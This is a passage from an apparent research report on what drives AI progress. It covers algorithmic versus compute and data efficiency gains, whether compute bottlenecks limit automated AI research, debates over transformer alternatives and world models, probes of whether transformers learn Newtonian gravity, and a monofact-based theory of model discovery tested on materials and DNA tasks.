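Suppose that, apart from the part no model can remove, the loss is a/C^p for an LSTM and b/C^q for a transformer, where C is compute and q is larger than p. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, the transformer needs an amount proportional to C^(p/q). The transformer's advantage, meaning the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, therefore grows as C^(1 − p/q). If p/q were 0.8, every thousandfold increase in C would multiply this advantage by about four.

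Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their measured curves to about 10^22 FLOP, the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, and got most of the way to the historical figure.

| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale | Share of the gain, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| More text for a given model size (Chinchilla) | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
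| Together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with only a 7.2-fold gain, about a fifth of the total from algorithms. Their fit assumed that the transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so it couldn't capture an advantage that grows with scale.

The measured yearly rate of algorithmic progress can therefore include gains that come only from scaling. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines developers who switch to transformers in 2018 and then only scale them up until 2025. If the transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold in that time, the standard method records a tenfold algorithmic improvement even though the developers didn't improve their algorithms after the switch. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger modern transformers appears to gain 63 percent a year in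 efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but nothing when compared with a slightly older transformer.

So the split between compute and architecture depends partly on how one assigns credit. The transformer and large amounts of compute were complements in the sense used earlier, because each would have achieved much less without the other.

The LSTM runs stayed under 10^17 FLOP, though, about five orders of magnitude below the scale in the table, and extrapolating that far turns a small error in the slope into a large error in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25 percent in each direction, the two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain. They acknowledge that nobody has tuned LSTMs as carefully as transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

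### Training data inside "algorithms"

Ho and colleagues counted any reduction in the text or model size needed for a given score as algorithmic progress, even if it came from better data. They acknowledged that their method can't distinguish better data from better algorithms.

Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data explains most algorithmic progress. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, and they spend billions of dollars on data. Ho finds this plausible because model architectures haven't changed enough to explain the gains. At a tenfold yearly gain, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their architectures don't differ by nearly that much.

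Some of the apparent gain also comes from not counting all the compute used. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance and took about 3 percent as much compute to train. Counting only the small model's training makes this look like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency.

Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from better data and better model recipes in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public text collection, then trained a model with every combination of recipe and collection. Losses on different collections aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. With 10^19 FLOP of training compute, switching from the oldest data to the newest was equivalent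 to a 12-fold increase in compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase.

Patel and Han concluded that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent, since adding their effects explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. But the growth rates they report suggest more overlap. Data alone improved efficiency 1.51-fold a year and recipes alone 1.24-fold, so independent gains would combine to 1.87-fold a year. Changing both together gave only 1.57-fold. Over six years, that compounds to about 15-fold instead of 44-fold.

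Their experiment probably overstates the role of data at the largest scale. A small model has little capacity to waste, so careful filtering helps it a lot, whereas a huge model can train on mediocre text with little harm. Patel and Han also think that efficiency was never the main benefit of better training recipes. Much of that work went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down, and its benefit is counted as more compute.

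In one of Patel and Han's odd results, The Pile, a collection that includes research papers from PubMed and arXiv, did worse than an older and much smaller set of pages linked from Reddit. They attribute this to the test, which consists of questions in ordinary English prose. A test of scientific reasoning could easily have ranked the two collections the other way. Most of the newer collections are also selections from the same crawl of the web, so the improvement came largely from choosing better text from a fixed supply, which can't continue indefinitely.

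Byrnes reached a more even split with a cruder method. Nanochat, a recent small model, matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. He guesses that this 600-fold saving is the product of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software tuned to the chips, and 8-fold from better data. He describes himself as far from an expert, and the breakdown is only a plausibility check.

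### Whether AI research is short of compute or of ideas

Research into better AI methods also uses compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the worry that nobody knows what works in machine learning without running experiments, so past some point more or cleverer researchers would add little without more compute. Forethought disagrees, and thinks that thought can replace compute more easily in AI research than economists find one input can replace another in other industries. The dispute matters because a shortage of compute could prevent the "software intelligence explosion" that some forecasters expect, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on existing chips.

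Economists describe the trade-off with a formula for research output F, given compute K and labor L:

F = (γK^s + (1 − γ)L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

γ sets how much weight compute gets, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Above 1 they are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. Set γ to one half, start with one unit of each input, and multiply the researchers by 100. If σ is 2, output rises 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and no number of researchers would ever push it past double.

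*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a firm responds to that change by using far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. The paper's estimate is σ = 2.58, well into the range where ideas can replace compute.

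They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers may need experiments near the size of the latest models. Such experiments took more compute as the models grew. With the number of these experiments in place of raw compute, the same data gave σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

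Neither estimate deserves much weight. They come from 27 yearly observations of four firms. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, which is one of the two inputs whose trade-off they wanted to measure. The higher estimate also depends on how they calculated the price of compute. A different calculation lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1.

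*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a middle case, σ = 1, in which compute has about two-thirds of the weight in research output. Doubling only the number of researchers then multiplies output by 2^(1/3), an increase of just 26 percent. This cuts the estimated returns to extra research effort about threefold, low enough that self-improvement would fizzle out. The post proposes giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets to measure the trade-off instead of inferring it from spending.

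Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, ran nearly the reverse of that experiment, fixing the budget and varying the researcher. They wrote eight tasks of the kind AI developers work on, such as choosing pretraining data. The model under test described an experiment, a separate coding agent wrote the code, ran it on one chip and reported back, and the cycle repeated for up to 40 hours of chip time. The 24 human experts worked through the same agent with the same budget. At least two of them attempted each task, and their best attempt became the standard for it.

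A model's multiplier is the expert's compute divided by the model's compute at the same score, so a model that needs 20 chip-hours where the expert needed 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, got 0.03. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

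So on these tasks, choosing better experiments does replace compute. Extra reasoning may too. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran. This made it 1.38 times as efficient and cost 53 percent more, but the uncertainty range includes no gain.

Other results from the same study point the other way. The models' final scores, regardless of speed, doubled only every 14.6 months and didn't accelerate. When the models had to work without knowing how their answers would be scored, the multiplier fell by about half, though with only four tasks that could be chance. Among 540 of the models' chosen solutions, none contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' solutions, so good scores on TasteVal evidently don't require invention. Its tasks are also quick to check, run on one chip, and come with the problem already chosen, though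 choosing the problem is often the hardest part of science.

Even a very good experimenter may need large runs to recognize a good idea. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many changes that look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Small runs can also understate a method's value, as they did with the transformer, whose advantage was modest in small models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until there is enough training compute to use it. Automating research would then produce many good algorithms that had no benefit until more hardware was available.

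### From benchmark scores to discoveries

Measuring a better method by the compute it saves works only if the old method could have reached the same score with more compute. That assumption is reasonable for predicting Wikipedia text, but it may fail for proving an open conjecture. If a 2019 method could never have found the proof, the gain from better methods can't be expressed as a finite compute saving. The main historical estimates also stop in 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the past two years. Epoch AI estimates that the early reasoning models brought an improvement equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but that estimate comes from exam-style benchmarks.

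How much each input contributed to past progress doesn't show which one limits progress now either, because that depends on how much an increase in each would add. For example, switching to transformers could account for most of a decade's gain but produce no further gains.

The most direct test would be to train a model with 2023 methods and 2026 compute, then try it on problems that current models have solved. Ho notes that we can't tell from historical data what GPT-4's techniques would have achieved with ten times the compute. Finding out would take a very expensive training run with methods the developer already knows are worse.

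## Arguments and experiments on whether a new architecture is needed

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that replacing recurrent networks with transformers accounted for most of the efficiency gained from better methods by 2023. Another new architecture could conceivably bring an equally large gain. Several researchers go further and argue that current models lack some mechanism that discovery requires, so more compute and text won't be enough.

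### Zahavy and the missing jump

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) presents the most precise version of this claim. Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, accepts that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but argues that they cannot do abduction. He takes these three kinds of inference from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a known rule to a known case, like running a program on an input. Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results, like writing a function that passes a set of tests. Abduction invents a cause that would explain a surprising result. Someone who finds the street wet in the morning and supposes that it rained has made an abduction, which could be wrong because a burst pipe would also explain the water.

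His test case is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory fit the data well. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall equally fast, and astronomers attributed the one known anomaly, a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error left to learn from. Einstein started from a thought experiment. A person falling from a roof feels no gravity, and a physicist in a closed box accelerating through space would see dropped objects fall as they do on Earth. He inferred that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing and made this an axiom.

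Zahavy regards much of what followed as deduction. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the final equations by 1913, but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption about static fields and lost two years. Zahavy thinks a current language model that started from Einstein's assumptions could plausibly have derived the theory and could have found the mistake. But the model couldn't have supplied those starting assumptions, Zahavy argues, because it has read about falling but has no sensory experience of it.

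Zahavy's complaint is mostly about data and training, although he calls the models "structurally incapable" of the jump. He proposes that AI systems learn by acting in simulated worlds, where a system could in effect cut the elevator's cable and see what happens. His example is Google DeepMind's Genie, which is itself a transformer.

The point about prediction error holds for training, but a user can ask a finished model to look for contradictions between theories. Zahavy accepts this, and thinks a model could plausibly notice that a constant speed of light contradicts Newton's absolute time. He also holds that the puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark require abduction, since each gives only two to five examples of a hidden rule. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro was solving 54.2 percent of the puzzles in the harder second version by December 2025.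 So by Zahavy's own standard, the models could already do some abduction. His remaining claim is that physical axioms need something like bodily experience. He supports it with one historical case and no experiment, and the way Einstein reached his axioms doesn't rule out other ways.

### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and later founded AMI Labs, thinks that language models predict the wrong thing. In an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that generative models learn to reproduce every detail of their training data. This works for text because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens only has to output 100,000 probabilities. Video is much harder because even a tiny grey image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, could be any of about 10^9,864 images, and much of the detail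 depends on things the camera never recorded.

Scientists avoid this problem by discarding details. The ideal gas law predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and amount, and ignores the position of every molecule. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), also discards details. One network, the encoder, turns each observation into a simplified representation, and another predicts the representation of what comes next instead of its pixels. The main difficulty is that the encoder can make prediction trivial by giving every observation the same representation.

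LeCun also wants a "world model" that predicts the results of actions, so that a system can plan by searching for actions that reach a goal. He says a pure language model produces its answer piece by piece without any search. He considers generating many answers and choosing the best a very primitive kind of search, and would rather have systems search among abstract representations than strings of words.

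LeCun calls JEPA an architecture, but in this report's terms it mainly changes the training method, specifically what the network has to predict. Meta's JEPA models for video use transformers. His complaint is also about data, since he wants models to learn from video and other measurements as well as text.

He held to this position after the first famous proofs. In October 2026, he said that language models excel at predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, while the real world is far less predictable (*AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, The Korea Times, 2026). His evidence was that no robot can do what an untrained 10-year-old can, and no car drives itself everywhere, though teenagers learn to drive in a few hours. Those are real gaps, but "predictable" is an odd description of a proof that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859. Its individual steps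 may be predictable once someone has the idea. A better explanation for the models' success is that computers can check mathematics and code.

LeCun doesn't expect his own approach to succeed quickly. According to Brown University (2026), he thinks that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they are on a good path to human-level intelligence.

### Chollet's program search

François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, wants AI to learn by writing programs. In program synthesis, a computer searches for a short program that reproduces a few examples and then runs it on new cases. This can work with two or three examples, whereas a neural network usually needs many. But the search can be very large, since 50 basic operations allow 50^10, or about 10^17, programs of ten steps. If a neural network could narrow each step to three plausible operations, 59,049 programs would remain.

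This is roughly the combination that Chollet favors. Turing Post describes it as a complement to deep learning, with the trained network narrowing the search and the program supplying the abstraction. In January 2025 he and Mike Knoop founded Ndea to build it. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* quotes a post in which he called it a bet on a different path to AI "capable of true invention". His criticism concerns both architecture, in a broad sense, and the training method. Under his approach, learned knowledge would sit in programs instead of weights, and search would partly replace the gradual adjustment of weights.

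The record on ARC-AGI supports him in part. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* counts 25 documented approaches from before language models arrived in 2024. None reached 20 percent, and the best were program searches. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a later system that searched for programs with a language model's help and scored 77.1 percent on the first version of the benchmark and 26.0 percent on the second. But Jeremy Berman, another entrant, replaced the Python programs in his system with plain English instructions, and with the Grok-4 model it scored 79.6 and 29.4 percent, slightly higher than the other system. The search seems to have mattered more than whether the solutions were written as code.

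*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found that scores fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3 from the first version of the benchmark to the second for every kind of system, including program synthesis. It attributes the drop to a shared weakness at combining known rules in new ways. If other systems fell short because they lacked program synthesis, systems that use it should have dropped less. The scores come from 2025, so they are better evidence of how the methods compare than of what current models can do.

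*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, calls the "refinement loop" the year's main advance. In such a loop, a system repeatedly improves a program or model in response to feedback. This is close to what Chollet wanted, but developers mostly achieved it by running ordinary language models in a loop. The same is roughly true of automated theorem proving. A proof in Lean is a kind of program that a checker accepts or rejects, so searching for one is very like program synthesis.

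### Variables that nobody measured

*Discovery Foundation Models* (2026), by the startup researchers Yang, Yin and Wu, makes a more general argument. It describes an ordinary AI task as a package containing a problem, a representation of it, a goal, tools and an evaluator. However much a model searches within the package, "A fixed representation cannot express a variable it omits." More attempts also won't help if two explanations predict the same measurements, or if the evaluator doesn't account for the property that matters.

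Suppose a drug raises a health score by 10 points in people with a certain gene and lowers it by 10 points in everyone else, and half of the patients have the gene. The average effect is then zero at every dose. A model that can use only records of doses and scores won't find that the gene determines the drug's effect, however large the model is. A researcher might notice that the treated patients' scores vary unusually widely, suspect a hidden difference between them, and order genetic tests.

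The argument is valid and almost true by definition, but it may not describe language models. A fixed set of input columns limits what a statistical model can express, whereas a language model can write "perhaps these patients differ genetically" and define a new variable. Whether it does so unprompted depends on its training. Yang and colleagues mostly blame training and evaluation, which reward competence on problems that someone else has already framed. They say their category isn't tied to any neural architecture, and they promote their own system, Zetema, as the remedy. No change in training can replace the genetic test itself, so that part of the problem is a shortage of experimental data.

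### A transformer that learned planetary orbits

The best-known experiment on whether prediction leads to theory, reported in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), uses planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to much else. The experiment tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's law.

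Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the positions of the planets and the sun in sequences of 1,000 observations, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the positions.

To see what the transformer had learned, Vafa and colleagues used an "inductive bias probe". A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some explanations over others when the data fit many. They made up 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the right answer depended only on the state of a solar system (its masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They fine-tuned the transformer, or trained it a little further, on each dataset separately and recorded its answers for orbits outside that dataset. If the transformer had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have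 given similar answers for systems in similar states. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

They also tested the law of gravity directly. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on the true forces at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. For one sample of systems the search returned

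F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂)

and for another it returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. Five samples produced five different laws, all wrong. As a check, Vafa and colleagues ran the same procedure on a simple program that received the true state of each system, and recovered Newton's law all five times. They concluded that the transformer relied on rules of thumb that worked for one task at a time.

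### The same probe on five architectures

The orbit experiment involved only a transformer, so it couldn't show whether another architecture would do better. Vafa and colleagues compared architectures on two smaller problems: a marker that moves left and right along a line of five positions, and the board game Othello. They trained a transformer, two kinds of recurrent network (a simple RNN and an LSTM), and two versions of Mamba, a newer design that carries forward a running summary of the sequence instead of looking back at all of it. Every network's top prediction was always a legal move on the line and was legal about 90 percent of the time in Othello.

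The probe then gave two scores. The "same state" score is high if a network gives the same answer to different move histories that lead to the same position. The "different state" score is high if it distinguishes histories that lead to different positions. For both, 1 is perfect and 0 means no information. The last column of the table shows how often each network, after further training, correctly judged which Othello player had more tiles.

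| Architecture | Line, same state | Line, different state | Othello, same state | Othello, different state | Tile question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 85.7% |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 88.0% |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 88.9% |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 88.2% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 90.1% |

The transformer came last on the line task but had the best "same state" score in Othello, and no architecture did well on both Othello scores. On the tile question, the transformer came second, about one point behind Mamba-2. The probe scores are also an imperfect guide to usefulness, since training the transformer to predict Othello moves lowered both of its Othello scores but raised its accuracy on the tile question from 79.8 to 88.9 percent.

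All five networks tended to treat two different boards as the same if both allowed the same legal moves. Predicting the next move requires only knowing which moves are legal, so this fault points to the training method rather than to any one architecture.

### Objections to the orbit experiment

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens. Vafa and colleagues sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, and their network started with an unrelated random vector for each bin. It therefore had to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. After 20 billion tokens it had learned this only roughly, and a network without accurate distances can't compute a force that depends on distance. In a simplified test, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data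 to learn an equally good map of the bins.

They then trained a transformer on coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added to keep small errors from building up, and varied how many past positions it received. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, which is enough to work out a planet's position and velocity, a linear formula could recover the force from its internal activity almost exactly.

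So transformers can represent Newton's law. But Liu and colleagues chose to give the network two positions because they already knew the form of the law. The network given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer choosing by prediction error would have kept the network that learned Kepler's laws and discarded the one that learned Newton's. This small experiment illustrates Zahavy's point about missing error signals, which concerns the training objective.

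Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning destroyed what the probe was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the trained network's weights fixed and fitted only a linear formula to its internal activity. On systems unlike those in the training data, the formula's force estimates correlated 0.91 with the true forces. The correlation was 0.45 for a linear formula applied directly to the positions and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and the network's encoding of speed and distance weakened as it adapted to that data.

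Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it has. Internò and colleagues found a supernova simulation that their networks had failed to learn, yet fine-tuning still produced fairly good answers, apparently because the networks learned the task during the test. On orbits, though, the network's estimates were off by about 25 percent on average even without fine-tuning, so it had learned an approximation of the law.

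Another weakness is that the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which the transformer could hardly infer from positions because a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the transformer two true force values from every test system. The program that recovered Newton's law had an easier task because it received the masses directly.

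These objections weaken the conclusion that the transformer had learned nothing like gravity, but they do less to weaken its relevance to discovery. Internò and colleagues could find the force inside the network because they already had the concept of force and knew the right values, and a scientist making a discovery has neither. Vafa and colleagues tested what a network does with a new problem, which is closer to what a scientist needs, although fine-tuning on narrow data is a poor way to pose such a problem.

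Three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also tested. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, with no hint that these numbers were forces, and had to predict the other 440. Most of the answers were poor. The models had surely read Newton's law thousands of times, so they failed to recognize where it applied. However, the prompt asked for numbers rather than a law, and the models are now well over a year old.

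### The case for general methods

Liu and colleagues got a transformer to produce Newton's law by building part of the answer into it. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers who build in human knowledge are usually overtaken in the long run. In chess, many had tried to encode the way masters think, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mainly on massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones. Built-in knowledge helped at first and then held the systems back, while methods that could use more computing power kept improving. Sutton named search and learning as two such methods, and advised researchers to build in ways of making discoveries rather than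 the discoveries people have already made.

Architecture can still matter under Sutton's bitter lesson. The transformer fits the lesson because it assumes little about its input and improves greatly with more compute. Sutton later criticized language models, however, for learning from people's writing instead of from experience. His examples also come from fields where a computer could easily tell a win from a loss or a correct label from a wrong one. This is largely true of mathematics but not of most laboratory science, where good built-in assumptions may be more useful because experiments are so expensive.

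Small experiments can't reliably identify a successor to the transformer because the ranking of architectures can change with scale. Yi Tay and colleagues at Google compared ten architectures at a range of sizes in 2022 and found that the best performer changed with size. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with compute. The LSTM's win on Vafa and colleagues' five-position line, after training on 10 million tokens, is therefore very weak evidence about large models.

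Only a full-size training run can show for certain whether a new design works, and companies have little reason to pay for one while transformers are still improving. The transformer's dominance is therefore partly a result of earlier investment.

### Rivals to the transformer in 2025 and 2026

Small, specialized networks have produced the most striking results. The Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly applies one small network to a puzzle, scored 45 percent on the first version of ARC-AGI with 7 million parameters, about 25,000 times fewer than GPT-3. *ARCANA* (2026) describes a system of 48 million parameters that scored 32.5 percent on the second version, 6.5 points above a Grok-4 system that searched for programs. It ran within the contest's limits of four modest chips, 12 hours and no internet connection. When its developers removed the component that adjusts the network's weights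 to each puzzle, accuracy fell by 7.5 percent. This gives some support to the view that frozen weights are to blame for the lack of discoveries.

These results show that a network designed for puzzles can solve them far more efficiently than a general one, but not that it can do anything else. GPT-5.2 Pro, a general model, still scored much higher than either small network on the second version. Nobody has shown that the small designs keep their advantage when learning mathematics or biology from text.

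Most of the alternatives to transformers that companies use are hybrids. IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 2, both from 2025, replace most of the attention layers with Mamba-2 layers so that processing long inputs takes less compute. For discovery, this has the same effect as having more inference compute. There is no public example of an alternative architecture that has enabled a kind of discovery that isn't possible with transformers.

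### What the proofs of 2026 rule out

The proofs are strong evidence against the broad claim that models trained to predict text can only recombine old ideas and so can't discover anything. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a recombination of old ideas, then recombination can produce one of the most prized results in mathematics.

Defenders of the narrower claims reply that proving a stated conjecture is deduction, whereas a scientist has to invent a theory. Zahavy drew this distinction in January 2026, before the famous results, so it was not invented in response to them. He noted that a theorem prover begins with a specific conjecture, while Einstein had no theorem to prove. Yang and colleagues likewise treat any task with a fixed problem and evaluator as ordinary problem-solving, even if the solution is new. The Riemann hypothesis fits that description, because Bernhard Riemann supplied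 the conjecture and a computer could check a proposed proof.

The reply is only partly convincing, because finding a proof, unlike checking one, takes much more than deduction. At every step a mathematician could make an enormous number of valid deductions, nearly all of them useless. So mathematicians often look for a lemma that would give them the theorem if it were true, and then try to prove the lemma. Guessing what would account for a desired result has the same form as abduction. Long proofs also tend to need new definitions that aren't in the original statement, so the representation isn't fixed either.

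Zahavy himself writes that the jump is necessary in every field, and that formal systems take the place of the physical world in mathematics. If that's right, the proofs are evidence that language models can make the jump, at least when a checker quickly rejects their bad guesses.

The proofs don't show that models can choose the question or the axioms. Einstein also had no equivalent of a proof checker. The decisive measurement, of starlight bending around the sun, came years after he finished general relativity. No AI system has yet produced a physical theory of comparable scope. Zahavy would say that current models lack the necessary mechanism. It is also possible that the same models would invent good theories if they could test them as quickly as they can check proofs.

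Simulated worlds with made-up laws of physics could help to separate these explanations. A model could run unlimited experiments there, propose a theory in its own terms, and test the theory's predictions on new cases within seconds. The orbit experiment was similar, but the transformer only received observations of the planets and could not choose what to measure. If language models worked out the laws of such worlds but still produced no theories in real laboratories, the likely cause would be that real experiments are slow and scarce. If they failed in the simulated worlds even with unlimited experiments, the case for a missing mechanism would be much stronger.

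## Experiments that change the training data

To test whether data is the limit, researchers have to keep the network the same and change its training data, the reverse of an architecture comparison. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) did this by varying how many facts appeared exactly once in the training set, a number they think governs how much a model can discover.

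### Facts that appear only once

Their reasoning starts from the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method published in 1953 for judging how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on her list. The method gives the next bird about a 20 percent chance of belonging to a species she hasn't listed. If nearly every species had turned up several times, her list would probably be almost complete. Statisticians call the chance that the next item is new the missing probability mass.

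In 2024 the computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this method to explain hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. They assumed that each document states one fact, and defined the monofact rate as the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match real frequencies, has to produce unseen statements about as often as they really occur. If the monofact rate is 20 percent, about 20 percent of the model's output will be statements that weren't in its training data. Kalai and Vempala also assumed that the training data gives no clue to which unseen statements are true, as with the year a novel came out. False statements vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that 20 percent will be false.

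Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that no model could discover anything under those assumptions, so they dropped the assumption that all unseen statements are equally plausible. In their version, the training data makes some unseen statements plausible without settling whether they are true. These statements form the frontier, and each is true with a probability between two limits, α and β. Almost every unseen statement outside the frontier is false. They define a discovery as a true statement on the frontier.

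This explains why discoveries and false statements rise together. A model that proposes frontier statements will make, on average, one false statement per discovery if each has an even chance of being true, and nine if the chance is one in ten. It can improve this ratio by proposing only the safest candidates, but existing data had nearly settled those. To avoid false statements entirely, it would have to propose nothing at the frontier, and so would make no discoveries.

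### The bounds on discovery

Uzunoglu and colleagues proved a lower and an upper bound on discovery. Without the terms that vanish as the training set grows, the bounds are:

α(1 − ρ)(μ − c) ≤ D ≤ β(μ + c)

D is the probability that the model outputs a discovery, and μ is the monofact rate. The calibration error c measures how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies. The leakage ρ is the fraction of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier.

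If the monofact rate is 0.2, the calibration error is 0.05, the frontier limits are 0.1 and 0.5, and leakage is 0.5, the lower bound is 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 0.0075 and the upper bound is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.125. Between 1 in 133 and 1 in 8 of the model's statements would then be discoveries. With 10,000 training documents and 95 percent confidence, the sampling terms left out above widen the range to roughly 0.005 to 0.14.

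Doubling the monofact rate to 0.4 gives a range of 0.0175 to 0.225, which overlaps most of the old one. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that a model with more monofacts will discover more, only that both limits rise if everything else stays the same. Uzunoglu and colleagues concede that α and β are hard to estimate in practice, so the support for their claim comes mainly from their experiments.

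### Materials and DNA

In the first task, the model had to give a material's exact formula from its chemical elements, some target properties, and the positions of the atoms in the crystal, without being told which atom was which. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. In this task, a monofact was a combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that occurred in only one training example.

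In the second task, the model received a DNA sequence of 200 bases and the desired change in gene activity in three kinds of human cell, and had to name the single edit that produced it. A sequence counted as a monofact if no other training example shared more than 150 bases with it.

Uzunoglu and colleagues used two open models, gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI and Gemma 3 12B from Google, whose original training data ended before the test answers appeared. They built training sets with 11 monofact rates, from 0 to 100 percent. In the first stage, the models learned to answer directly from 10,000 examples for materials or 20,000 for DNA, with three separately drawn sets at each rate. In the second stage, the models learned from 4,000 more examples that included reasoning written by Claude Opus 5.

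In both tasks, both models recovered more of the withheld answers as the monofact rate rose. The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b found the right material at least once in 16 attempts after the second stage.

| What the model received | No monofacts | Half monofacts | All monofacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements, properties and atom positions | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Elements and properties only | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

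Most of the gain came in the second half of the range, and the difference between none and half is close to the margin of error. The bounds, by contrast, rise linearly.

More reasoning raised the success rate at every monofact rate but didn't remove the advantage of monofacts. In this experiment, the choice of training data still mattered even with extra inference compute.

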